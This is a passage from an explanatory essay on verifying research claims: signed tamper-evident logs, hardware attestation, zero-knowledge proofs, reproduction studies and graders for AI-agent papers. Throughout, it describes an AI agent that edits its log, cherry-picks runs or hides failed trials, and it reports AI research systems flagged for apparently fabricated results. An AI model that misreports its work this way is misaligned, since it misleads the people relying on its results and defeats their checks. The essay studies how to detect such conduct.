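Luo and colleagues created some of their test cases by changing a project's code so that test data leaked into training, then altering the logs to match. A researcher could just as easily alter a log to hide a leak. Keita and Homan point out that popular tools for recording experiments, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, let researchers decide what to record and which runs to share, and change the logs before sharing them. Even working code shows only that a program can produce results of a certain kind, not that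 it produced the ones in the paper.

Suppose the agent's log records 31 repairs in 40 trials. The agent could later claim 35 by changing one digit in the log. Three measures together can expose the change.

The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed rule computes from a file. A toy rule might start with a total of zero. For each digit in the record, it multiplies the total by 41, adds the digit, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For "31 of 40", the digits are 3, 1, 4 and 0, and the totals are 3, 124, 103 and 235. For "35 of 40", the totals are 3, 128, 267 and 977. A verifier who already had the fingerprint 235 would see that the edited log did not match.

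The toy rule allows only 997 fingerprints, so the agent could quickly find a different record that also gives 235. Real systems use rules such as SHA-256, which allows 2²⁵⁶ fingerprints, or about 10⁷⁷, each written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

If only the agent holds the hash, it can edit the log, compute a new hash and present the two together, so the hash is no evidence that the log is unchanged. The agent therefore has to send the hash to an outsider when the run ends. The outsider adds a timestamp, which shows that the log existed in that form by that date. If the agent sent the hash 235 on 3 March, it cannot later pass off a log with the hash 977 as the one from that day.

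The verifier still needs to know that the timestamp came from the outsider, not the agent. The outsider therefore signs the hash and the date with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The agent can show people the signed statement for 235 but cannot forge one for 977.

But the outsider would still have signed 977 if the agent had changed 31 to 35 before computing the hash. To prevent this, something other than the agent has to record the run as it happens.

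### Keita and Homan's proposal

Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to require signed records of this kind for experimental results. They set out six properties that any system for producing the records must have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The observer, the program that records the run, must not change the computation |
| Data blindness | The observer must never read the dataset, though it may record its size |
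| Execution-binding | The record must tie the reported numbers to a particular run, with hardware activity to match |
| Tamper-evidence | A change to any part of the record, even one character of output, must invalidate the signature |
| Author-key separation | An independent service must hold the signing key |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author |

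Their own system, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment.
2. The observer copies everything the program prints and picks out the results. It also hashes the source code and repeatedly measures how hard the processors and memory are working.
3. When the session ends, the observer computes a single SHA-256 hash of the whole record and sends only those 64 characters to the signing service.
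4. The service signs the hash and returns the signature.
5. The author receives a signed report and an archive of the source code, and anyone can check the report on a public website.

The dataset never leaves the author's machine, and the service does not receive the results either. This protects privacy, but the service cannot verify that the hash comes from a real run. It has to rely on the observer, which runs on a computer the author controls.

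Keita and Homan express the guarantee as an upper limit on the chance that an altered record passes the check:

P(altered record passes) ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging the signature, and ε_hash is the chance of finding another record with the same hash. Both are practically zero. But the formula covers only changes made after the observer has recorded the run, so it doesn't account for an author who tricked the observer.

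A program can easily print invented results without doing any work. K-Veritas checks for this by comparing the results with the hardware activity. One record in its public registry covers the training of a small language model for 2 hours and 23 minutes, with graphics processor (GPU) use peaking at 99%. Another record, of an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds, shows no measurable processor activity. According to its report, there were too few measurements to judge whether they reflect a real computation.

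A more determined cheat could run a program that does heavy computation but also prints whatever results they want. Keita and Homan seem too optimistic when they reply that this takes most of the work of real research. An author could train an ordinary model, which takes computing time but no new idea, and have the program print a better score than the model achieved. Anyone who read the archived code could discover this, but K-Veritas lets authors withhold files and include only their hashes.

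K-Veritas can also log each action an AI agent takes, such as running a program or writing a file. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone deletes the entry for trial 17, the hash stored in the entry for trial 18 no longer matches the entry before it, and a verifier can see where the chain breaks. The system also has to write each entry before the action takes effect. Keita and Homan reject logs that depend on an agent following instructions to keep them, since a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry.

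They acknowledge that a signed record does not fix a badly designed experiment, that someone who stole the service's key could sign anything, and that software alone cannot defend against an author who has tampered with the operating system or hardware. They also acknowledge that the scheme works only if authors use it, and that a large conference would need permanent storage, regular key changes and audits of the service.

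### Cost, privacy and honest authors

The system would be voluntary at first. Keita and Homan expect conferences to take three to eight years to reach the final stage, in which they would reject papers without a signed record or examine them more closely. To the objection that this creates extra work, they reply that authors only have to add a prefix to a command, which they compare to installing a logging library. That is plausible for an experiment that runs from a single command, but less convincing for a paper that combines months of runs on several machines, because the author would have to seal each run and show which record supports which number.

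Companies may object that a detailed record would reveal trade secrets. Keita and Homan would let them submit a minimal one, with only the final results, timestamps, software versions and random seeds. Such a record would satisfy the rule but be almost as easy to fake as a table. Without measurements of hardware activity, a verifier cannot check that the computation matches the results, which is one of the six required properties.

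They argue that the rule would benefit honest researchers, whose results currently look no more credible than invented ones. This is their reply to the complaint that the rule punishes honest researchers for the misconduct of a few. It is a good argument as long as honest authors can produce a record much more easily than dishonest ones. It fails for an honest author who cannot install the observer on a shared computer, or whose runs finished before the rule existed.

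Keita and Homan concede that determined cheats will find ways around the system. They aim to make cheating harder, so that an author who now needs only a text editor would have to run a real computation or tamper with an operating system. Even an imperfect record can therefore be useful evidence. They worry more that a single signing service would have too much power over which results count as legitimate. They propose several independent services, and would let conferences accept papers without a signed record and reject papers with one.

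### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide a record that does not depend on the author's operating system. They run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier can then confirm that a particular program ran on genuine protected hardware.

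*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tests a private model on a private set of questions inside a protected area of the hardware. The model's owner and the auditor each send their material there in encrypted form, so neither has to show it to the other. After the test, the hardware signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

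Their prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. Newer GPUs have protection built in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slowed a well-configured language model by about 1% to 3%, and training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%. Poor configuration could increase the slowdown when running a model to between 30% and 40%. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured speed, not whether the protection withstands attack. Producing and checking the attestation took about 1.2 seconds in the tests reported in *EnclaveX* (2026).

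The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and, to some extent, whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that recent designs have given up resistance to physical attacks for speed, so an attestation is more convincing when the computer belongs to a cloud company than when it is in the claimant's office. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the GPU version also requires data-centre hardware. The K-Veritas registry includes a small language model whose author used a consumer graphics card and so could not have obtained a GPU attestation.

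### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how it works for an AI model. The claimant first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model that prevents the claimant from changing it later. The claimant then produces a proof that this model yields a certain output from a certain input. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the model.

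A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the claimant first turns them into equations. Many of these equations set a very long sum equal to a claimed total. In each round of checking, the verifier sends a random number, and the claimant replies with a short formula that must fit that number and the claimant's earlier answers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A claimant with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself or fail the final check against the commitment. This process resembles the debate that narrowed 40 trials to one, with random numbers in place of the opponent.

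Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one takes much longer. In the systems that Xia and colleagues review, a proof for one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took just over 13 minutes. For fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

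Proving is getting faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than that of the earlier system with 13 billion parameters. Some of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable's proofs do not yet keep the model secret.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, instead of proving each training step. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that the proof covers took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. The proof doesn't show whether the claimant ran the original experiments, but a verifier who only wants to know how well the model performs may not need to know that.

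These proofs are a poor fit for the agent's 40 trials. They cover a model's own calculations, but a repair trial also involves editing files, running other programs and testing the result. A signed log or attested hardware would suit that work better.

### What a perfect record leaves open

All these methods can show that a computation took place and produced a certain output, but none shows that the data were genuine. A valid signature on Surgisphere's analysis, like a certificate from the French agency cascad, would not have shown that the patients existed.

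A sound record can also document a bad method. In a study of immune-system genes, DiscoveryAgent identified groups of related genes by looking for names that began with the same letters. It therefore treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as related, which makes no biological sense. The records preserved this mistake accurately, and an audit later found it, but signing the records would not have improved the conclusion.

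A signature does not stop an author from copying a real number from the wrong line of a log, so a verifier still needs to trace the paper's numbers to the files they came from.

The hardest problem is work that the claimant leaves out. Suppose a useless method beats its rival by luck in 5% of runs. An author who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one win, and can submit a genuine signed record of the winning run. K-Veritas registers every run it observes, including failures, and lists the total in its report. But the author could make the 20 attempts unobserved, then repeat only the winning run under observation, using the same random seed. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness, because a claimant can choose which runs to certify.

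Automated research systems can select results in this way without anyone intending to deceive. Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist v2 choose among five versions of a project, ranked by their training and validation performance. When the test scores followed the same ranking, the system never chose the lowest-ranked version. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked version had the best one, the system chose it in 49% of 200 trials. The system's complete logs include the four versions it passed over, which a signed record of the chosen version would omit.

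An author can make such omissions easier to detect by registering a plan before the first run. Keita and Homan point out that a plan alone does not tie the reported numbers to a real run. They would let conferences require both a plan and a record of the run. If the agent's plan lists 40 named bugs, a verifier can check whether the signed log has an entry for each. An agent that had secretly tried 80 bugs before writing the plan and kept the 40 easiest would still pass.

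## What does re-running the work show?

If the agent hands over its program and the 40 bugs, a verifier can repeat the trials instead of relying on a record of them. Getting 31 repairs again would show that the program can produce the reported figure, but not that the agent got the figure by running it, or that the agent ever ran it at all.

Suppose the program makes random choices and the agent ran it three times, repairing 27 bugs, then 28, then 31, but reports only the 31. The code it hands over is genuine and works. A verifier who runs it once and gets 28 may reasonably attribute the difference to chance. If the agent also supplies the random seed from its third run, the verifier will get exactly 31 and still know nothing about the other two runs. Keita and Homan raise this objection to the checks conferences now carry out, since an author can submit working code and report a number from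 a more favourable run.

An exact match is better evidence than a close one, which could also come from a good guess. An author who had never run a program could hardly guess that it prints 0.61372, so a match on all five digits suggests that someone ran it before writing the paper.

### How conferences check artifacts

Many computing conferences have committees of volunteers who try out the artifacts behind accepted papers. They award badges defined by the Association for Computing Machinery, which sysartifacts, a website for systems conferences, sets out as follows:

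- "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have put their material in a public archive.
- "Functional" means that the material is documented, complete, consistent with the paper and in working order.
- "Results Reproduced" means that people other than the authors obtained the main results, partly with the authors' material.

Only the last badge requires anyone to compare results with the paper, and the match need not be exact. Under the guidelines on secartifacts, a similar site for security conferences, results should fall within an allowed tolerance, and authors can propose smaller versions of long experiments. The database conference ACM SIGMOD looks for the same overall behaviour, such as one algorithm being much faster than another, because exact response times depend on the hardware.

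These checks rarely decide whether a paper is published. At ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, authors volunteer for them after acceptance, and *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the outcome does not affect the acceptance decision.

### How often shared code works

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found artifacts for 298 of them, or 40%. They followed the authors' instructions, spent up to an hour fixing problems, and stopped any model training after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one.

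Of the 298 artifacts, 44% ran, but only 20% gave the claimed result, or about 8% of all the papers. Most of the others that ran lacked a file or setting, or did not output the number in the paper (one printed only "DONE!"). The time limits count against authors whose models take weeks to train, so more effort would probably have recovered some of the missing results.

A follow-up, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covered all kinds of security research at four other conferences. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 hours on 100 packages of code and data from ICSE. The newest survey is *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), in which five people, helped by AI coding agents, tried to reproduce each of 1,463 results from ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

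| Study | What the researchers tried to run | Ran | Gave the published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 298 artifacts from machine-learning security papers | 44% | 20% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 579 artifacts from applied security papers | 35% | No overall figure |
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 software engineering packages | 40% | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 results from 36 machine-learning papers | 83% | 70% |

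The 70% in the last row comes from a selective sample, so it does not show that most machine-learning papers are now reproducible. Wang and colleagues started from 742 papers that ICML had selected as especially good, and only 241 of those had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 at random, then dropped 14 that lacked usable material, needed too much computing power or depended on closed models. The papers were also new, so their software had had little time to go out of date.

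It is unclear how much evaluation committees help. In the 2023 study, more papers shared code after the first committee began work in 2020, but chance alone would produce such a difference about 7% of the time. Artifacts that had gone through a committee also seemed to run more often, but the study did not test that difference for statistical significance. Keita and Homan nevertheless cite the study as finding no significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked.

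The 2025 study found a clearer benefit at the ACSAC conference, where artifacts that the committee had examined were more likely to run, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. It found no clear difference at another conference, WiSec. ACSAC's evaluators work with authors for a month and let them fix problems, while WiSec's evaluators test what they receive and report the outcome. But authors choose whether to take part, so some of the benefit at ACSAC may come from careful authors volunteering.

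A "Results Reproduced" badge means that a committee reproduced the results at the time, but a later verifier may have to rely on the committee's finding. When Olszewski and colleagues tried to run artifacts with this badge, about a quarter did not run, mainly because the data were not public or the code needed special hardware.

### Checking agent-written papers automatically

Human evaluators cannot keep up with agents that produce papers and code in bulk. ReAgent, the system described in *Beyond the Text*, automates evaluation in six steps.

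1. It extracts the paper's claims. For each one it records the method, dataset, settings, measure and reported result, and where they appear in the paper.
2. It compares the claims with the code without running anything. It starts with the instructions and configuration files, finds the code that should carry out each claim, and looks for missing or altered methods.
3. It turns claims that need an experiment into targets, which specify what to run and what output would support the claim.
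4. It executes the targets. One agent plans the run, and another installs the software, fetches the data and starts the experiment. They may correct a file path but may not change the method.
5. It collects the evidence for each claim, including the commands, settings, logs and output files.
6. It decides whether to stop. If the evidence is insufficient, the planning agent revises the plan and tries again, until it has settled every claim or used up its budget.

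ReAgent then labels each tested claim matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and combines these labels with what it found in the code.

The researchers tested it on AutoSOTA, a collection of 188 projects by AI research agents. They classified 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent because the report, code, data or trained model was missing. They audited the remaining 96 by hand, with AI models suggesting possible problems in the code.

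ReAgent correctly judged whether the code matched the paper in 78% of projects, and whether the results held up when run in 91%. It got both right in 71%, compared with 35% for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, running on the same underlying model. The 91% is partly due to the makeup of the test set. Only 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, so a system that always judged that the results didn't hold up would have scored 66% on that question.

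ReAgent's flags also need checking. Its scores imply that it flagged 23 of the 28 projects with a mismatch between paper and code, but also 16 of the 68 without one, so about four in ten of its flags were wrong.

Eight of the 33 projects whose numbers were reproduced had code that did not match their claims. A verifier who only re-ran the code would have passed all eight, but ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. Such mismatches can involve a paper's main idea. For example, one report credited a lower error to a particular statistical technique, but its code used a different one.

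Many failed runs had practical causes. In one project, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation. It labelled the claim "blocked" because the lower score came from an incomplete run.

### Why an honest result may not return

Wang and colleagues divide the result of a re-run, Y, into three parts:

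Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average result the experiment would give if carried out as specified, D is the shift caused by doing something differently, and ε is random variation. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of ε but not D, so a verifier using the wrong settings can repeat an experiment a hundred times and still get the wrong answer.

Random seeds contribute to ε. They can determine a model's starting values and the order of its training examples, so two honest runs with different seeds rarely give the same score.

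Even with the same seed, different hardware can change the result. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

Software also changes. Olszewski and colleagues found code from as late as 2022 that relied on a version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that the standard installer no longer offered. Fixing the software environment does not always help. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, tried 18 artifacts from research on using AI to test software vulnerabilities. Ten completed their stated procedure at first, and 11 did after repairs to the environment.

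Missing data are harder to replace. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on reverse-engineering computer chips, reproduced key results for 7 of 18 papers whose tools it could run. Most of the other attempts failed because chip images, labelled data or evaluation tools were unavailable. One artifact in the 2023 security study came without its data, and collecting new data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

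When an experiment uses a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model can update it without changing its name, or withdraw it, and then even the original author cannot repeat the run. A verifier could use saved outputs to check the later analysis, but not to confirm that the model produced them.

Even a very large gap between the original and reproduced results can have an innocent explanation. In *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), Hwang and colleagues tried to reproduce tests of Tree-Ring, a method for hiding a watermark in AI-generated images. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, the original paper reported 0.935 for rotated images, but they got 0.463. They concluded that the scores differed because rotating the finished image does not rotate the model's internal representation of it in the same way. The finding casts doubt on the watermark's resistance to rotation,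 but it is not evidence that anyone invented the original score.

A re-run can also fail because of the person or agent doing it. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. The models succeeded 76% of the time on average when working from the original code, and 93% of the time when given repaired code, a prepared software environment, scripts for each experiment and a written guide. A verifier who treated the earlier failures as evidence of false claims would have rejected many sound ones.

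### Setting a tolerance

A verifier should decide before a re-run how far its result may fall from the published one. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 82%, the average of five runs with different seeds that scored 81, 82, 82, 82 and 83. The standard deviation, s, is 0.71. The verifier plans one run with a new seed. Wang and colleagues use a standard formula for the range in which a further run should fall:

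mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of earlier runs, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables. For five runs and a 95% range, t is 2.78. The 1 under the square root accounts for variation in the new run, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the average. The range is 82 ± 2.2, or 79.8 to 84.2, so a re-run score of 80 is compatible with the paper, but 78 is not. Even if the paper is accurate, about one re-run in 20 will fall outside the range.

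Wang and colleagues apply the formula in the other direction, using five re-runs to judge one published score. They allow a margin of at least 1% of the average, so that a tiny difference does not count as a failure when all five runs agree closely. A published score fails if it is either too low or too high.

A fixed margin is simpler but doesn't account for how much a particular result varies. Under the 5% rule in the 2023 security study, a re-run that scored 81 would confirm a published score of 85. The 2025 study allowed 10%, so a re-run that scored 77 would also confirm it.

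Any tolerance wide enough to accept honest results will also accept some selectively reported ones. An author who reported 83, the best of the five runs, would pass. The range is also wider for noisy methods. If the five scores had been 77, 82, 82, 82 and 87, it would run from about 71 to 93, and a re-run inside it would be weak evidence for the claim.

The tolerance has to suit the claim as well. If the claim is that the paper's method beats a rival scoring 81, a re-run that scores 80 falls within the range but does not support the claim. The verifier would need to run both methods several times and compare the scores.

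### When a full re-run costs too much

The ICSE study took about six and a half hours of work per package, and training a large model can occupy an expensive cluster for weeks. A verifier who lacks the time or money for that can check part of the work instead.

A verifier can run a smaller experiment, with a smaller model or a tenth of the data. This can show that the code works and that the effect appears at that size, but the effect may shrink or vanish at full scale. Shortcuts can also lead a verifier to reject a true claim. In the ReAgent tests, one report claimed that a score had risen from 99.31 to 99.42. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42, but Codex ran a simplified version to save computing power and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement.

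If the claimant releases the trained model, the verifier can skip the training and test the model directly. Wang and colleagues accepted this approach for 398 of their 1,029 results. Testing the model confirms the score but doesn't show how the claimant trained it, and the training data may have included the test questions.

A verifier can test the training itself by spot-checking intermediate results. Suppose the claimant saved 100 copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier can load the fiftieth, continue training to the point of the fifty-first and compare the result with the saved copy, using about 1% of the computation of the full run. This comparison also needs a tolerance, because different hardware can give slightly different results. A match is evidence that this stretch of training happened as claimed, but it does not cover the other stretches or show that the training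 data were sound.

For work made up of many separate trials, the verifier can re-run a random sample. Suppose the agent claims 31 repairs, of which four are false, and the verifier checks ten of the 31. The false ones escape only if all four are among the 21 that the verifier leaves out, which has a probability of

21/31 × 20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28 ≈ 0.19

The verifier therefore has an 81% chance of finding at least one false repair. If only one of the 31 were false, the chance would fall to 32%, so a small sample is much better at detecting widespread falsification than a single altered result. The verifier must also choose the sample after the agent has handed over its results, or the agent could make sure those ten repairs were genuine. Because the sample comes from the trials the agent listed, it cannot reveal failed trials the agent left out.

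## Should a verifier refuse uncheckable evidence outright?

A verifier needs the agent's program and bugs to do spot checks and re-runs. Without them, it must still decide how to treat a statement like "we ran 40 trials, see the internal log". Refusing such evidence could mean following any of four rules, which lead to different beliefs about the claim. In the table, the verifier starts with a belief of 0.5. As in the earlier invented example, a bare report raises that to 0.61 and a log raises it to 0.95.

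| Rule | What the verifier does | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the claim as false | Concludes that the agent did not get 31 repairs | Near 0 |
| Give the evidence no weight | Ignores the sentence and keeps its earlier opinion | 0.50 |
| Give the evidence reduced weight | Counts the sentence as the word of an interested party | 0.61 |
| Admit the evidence on conditions | Ignores the sentence unless the agent adds a record, an independent witness or a penalty it will pay if the claim is false | 0.50, or 0.95 with a log |

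Treating the claim as false because the log is missing is reasonable only if an honest claimant would almost certainly have supplied the log. A verifier that gives the claim no weight may also decline to use the method, so the two rules can look the same in practice. They differ when new evidence arrives. If a second laboratory reports a similar repair rate, a verifier at 0.5 can raise its belief, while one that has recorded the agent as a fabricator has to withdraw an accusation.

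### A grading rule that presumes fabrication

In *ReasFlow*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) grade AI agents with a rule that treats unsupported results as false. They built ReasFlow, a system that does research in applied mathematics, and compared it with other systems on 35 tasks. Each system had two hours to run experiments on an algorithm it had designed earlier. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read each system's report and the files it left.

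The judges first had to check whether a system had left any result files in CSV or JSON format, or any log showing that a program had run. If it had left neither, they had to score the work 1 or 2 out of 10 for soundness and mark it as a hallucination. In the prompt, a polished report without such evidence is "fabricated by definition".

Once result files existed, the judges needed much stronger grounds to flag a report. They could flag it if its main numbers contradicted the files, if the files looked synthetic, or if it gave results for datasets or rival methods that appeared nowhere in the files. A missing file for a secondary result was not enough.

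| System | Tasks flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|
| ReasFlow with GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 26% |
| ReasFlow with GPT-5.1 | 37% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% |
| ARIS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| AI Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.4 | 100% |

These figures are not fabrication rates. Each judge graded every task three times, and one flag from any of the six gradings was enough to count a report as flagged. If each grading had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest report, 26% of honest reports would be flagged. The figures also combine reports that had no files with reports that contradicted their files. AI Scientist-v2 scored an average of 1.28 for soundness, so the rule about missing files probably explains most of its flags. It may have invented its results or saved real ones in a format the judges did not count. In their main text, He and colleagues use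 the more careful term "hallucination suspicion".

The rule is easier to defend here than in most settings. The systems controlled their own files and could save results with almost no effort. The competing systems also had instructions to save theirs as CSV or JSON. There was no patient privacy to protect and no data had been lost to an old disk failing, so an honest system had little excuse for not saving its results. But the rule is easy to evade, because a system that invents a table of results can write the same numbers to a CSV file.

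Other graders penalize missing evidence without calling it fabrication. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, gives a run with no evidence of execution a score of 1, or "unverifiable", provided the agent did not misrepresent what it had done. It reserves 0, or "disqualified", for breaches of integrity. The grading scheme in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, gives a 0 whether the provenance of crucial data is absent, contradicted or fabricated. However, that score covers only whether someone could inspect and repeat the work, and the scheme grades the science separately.

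*RECLAIM* also gives a score of 1 or 2 to any agent that says it could not get the data. If the evidence convinces the grader that the obstacle is real, the score stays low but the grader refers the case to a person. The designers could be this strict because they had already removed every paper whose materials were out of reach, which a journal or an auditor usually can't do.

### What strict refusal achieves

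Refusing unsupported claims removes the reward for inventing them. Suppose a verifier gives one point for a proven success, half a point for an unsupported one and nothing for an admitted failure. An agent that has failed then gains half a point by lying. If unsupported successes also earn nothing, the agent gains nothing by lying. The verifier can achieve this by giving the evidence no weight, without declaring the claim false. Declaring it false would punish liars, but also honest claimants who have lost their records.

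A strict rule is also easy to apply. A program can check whether a log exists, and two verifiers who run it will get the same answer. Discounting a claim by the right amount requires estimating how often similar claimants lie, and AI judges are unreliable at weighing such things. Their verdicts shifted when researchers changed the label on a text or added copies of the same report.

The rule may also change what claimants do before anyone asks for evidence. Keita and Homan want conferences to count a computed result as evidence only if it comes with a verifiable record of the computation. They compare the record to the instrument a physical scientist must use to support a claim. They doubt that encouragement is enough, and cite a survey of 400 AI papers in which none documented everything needed for reproduction. The typical paper documented 20% to 30% of it. They would have conferences expect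 records for some time before requiring them, with a note on the review form when one is missing, so that honest authors have time to start keeping them.

Keita and Homan also point out that ICML forbids reviewers from writing their reviews with generative AI, because nobody can verify that such a review reflects a person's judgement. They argue that results deserve at least as much protection. But ICML's rule, as they describe it, doesn't make reviewers prove that they complied, so the comparison supports a ban on invented results more than a demand for signed records.

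### Who bears the cost of a strict rule

A strict verifier will reject many true claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 57% of the numbers their automatic checker left uncertified were traceable, so a verifier who called them all unsupported would have been wrong about most of them. Deliberate invention also seems uncommon among human scientists. Keita and Homan cite a review of 18 surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. The true figure may be higher, since about 14% said they had seen a colleague falsify data.

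Supporters of refusal can reply that giving the evidence no weight leaves the claim open, and that the claimant can come back with a better record. This works for an agent that can rerun its trials, but not for a researcher whose files from a 20-year-old study are gone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having a language model sort uncertified claims before a person reviews them. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 50 of the uncertified numbers traceable, and 40 of those 50 were.

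Strict rules also favour claimants with money. A large laboratory can pay for archives, data managers and computers that support hardware attestation, but a student with a consumer graphics card cannot. The best reply is that lax rules favour the same people. Without records, verifiers tend to fall back on reputation. Early readers of the MIT paper, for example, could rely on the author's university and the economists he thanked. A log gives an unknown researcher some way to compete with a famous one. This reply succeeds only if the required record is cheap to produce, so a conference that requires one should provide the tools and accept a simpler record from authors who cannot use them.

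The law or a contract forbids some claimants from sharing their evidence. Hospitals must protect patients' privacy, and companies may have promised their clients confidentiality. These claimants can often keep the data from the public and still let an approved outsider, such as the French agency cascad, examine them. This addresses many refusals, but not all. If a contract permits no outsider, the verifier cannot tell an honest claimant from one using the contract as an excuse. Giving the evidence no weight is then hard on an honest claimant, but it does not accuse them of dishonesty.

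Warnings are the hardest case. Suppose an engineer reports that a medical device sometimes delivers a fatal dose, and says the proof is in a company log she is not allowed to copy. If the verifier waits for the log, patients may die. A supporter of strict rules can reply that the verifier can act on a warning without accepting it. It can ask the regulator to inspect the log, or suspend use of the device for a few days, without deciding whether the fault exists.

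That reply is sound when the precaution does little harm and can be reversed. However, the Surgisphere paper in *The Lancet* was also an urgent warning. It reported excess deaths with hydroxychloroquine, and health authorities paused trials in response. The pauses were reversible, but they interrupted research on a possible treatment during a pandemic. Acting on an uncheckable warning can therefore do harm too, and the verifier has to compare that harm with the harm of ignoring the warning.

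### When the cost of error decides

A short calculation makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting does harm only if the claim is false, so it costs (1 − p) × A on average. Refusing does harm only if the claim is true, so it costs p × R. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × A < p × R

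which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R)

| Cost of a false acceptance, compared with a false rejection | Accept if the probability of truth exceeds |
|---|---|
| One quarter as high | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 4 times as high | 0.80 |
| 19 times as high | 0.95 |

If 57 of 100 unverified claims are true, accepting them all produces 43 errors and refusing them all produces 57. The verifier should therefore accept them if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a false acceptance does four units of harm and a false rejection does one, accepting them all does 172 units of harm and refusing them all does 57, so the verifier should refuse. The decision changes when a false acceptance is about 1.3 times as harmful as a false rejection.

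The 57% in this example comes from a measure of traceability, and a traceable number can still come from a bad experiment. It also rests on only 31 uncertified numbers, so the true share could be anywhere from a little under half to three-quarters. If a false acceptance is as bad as a false rejection, that range is too wide to settle whether the verifier should accept. Sorting the claims first would help. If the verifier kept only those that a language model judged traceable, and 80% of them were true, it could accept them even if a false acceptance were three times as bad as a false rejection. If it were four times as bad, accepting and rejecting would be equally good choices.

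The harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim depends on what the verifier plans to do with it. A programmer who reads that the agent's method fixed 31 of 40 bugs may want to try it on a spare copy of some software. Little is lost if the claim is false, so a belief of 0.61 is enough. A hospital that wants to let the method change the software in its infusion pumps should demand a far higher probability. Wrongly rejecting the engineer's warning could kill a patient, so even an improbable warning can justify suspending the device.

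Checking is often better than either accepting or refusing. Let p be the probability that the evidence is sound, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting then costs (1 − p) × A on average and refusing costs p × R, so a reliable check is worth doing if it costs less than both. Suppose p is 0.57, a false acceptance costs $400 and a false rejection costs $100. Accepting costs $172 on average and refusing costs $57, so a check is worth up to $57. If both errors cost $100, accepting costs $43 on average, and a check is worth up to that amount.

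The formula treats p as fixed, but a verifier's policy can change it. If claimants learn that the verifier accepts reports it cannot check, more of them will invent results. In the group of 100, another 15 false claims would bring the total to 58 false and 57 true, and the verifier should then refuse them all if accepting a false claim is as bad as refusing a true one. A verifier that wants to keep accepting unchecked claims therefore needs a way to discourage false ones.

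### Random audits

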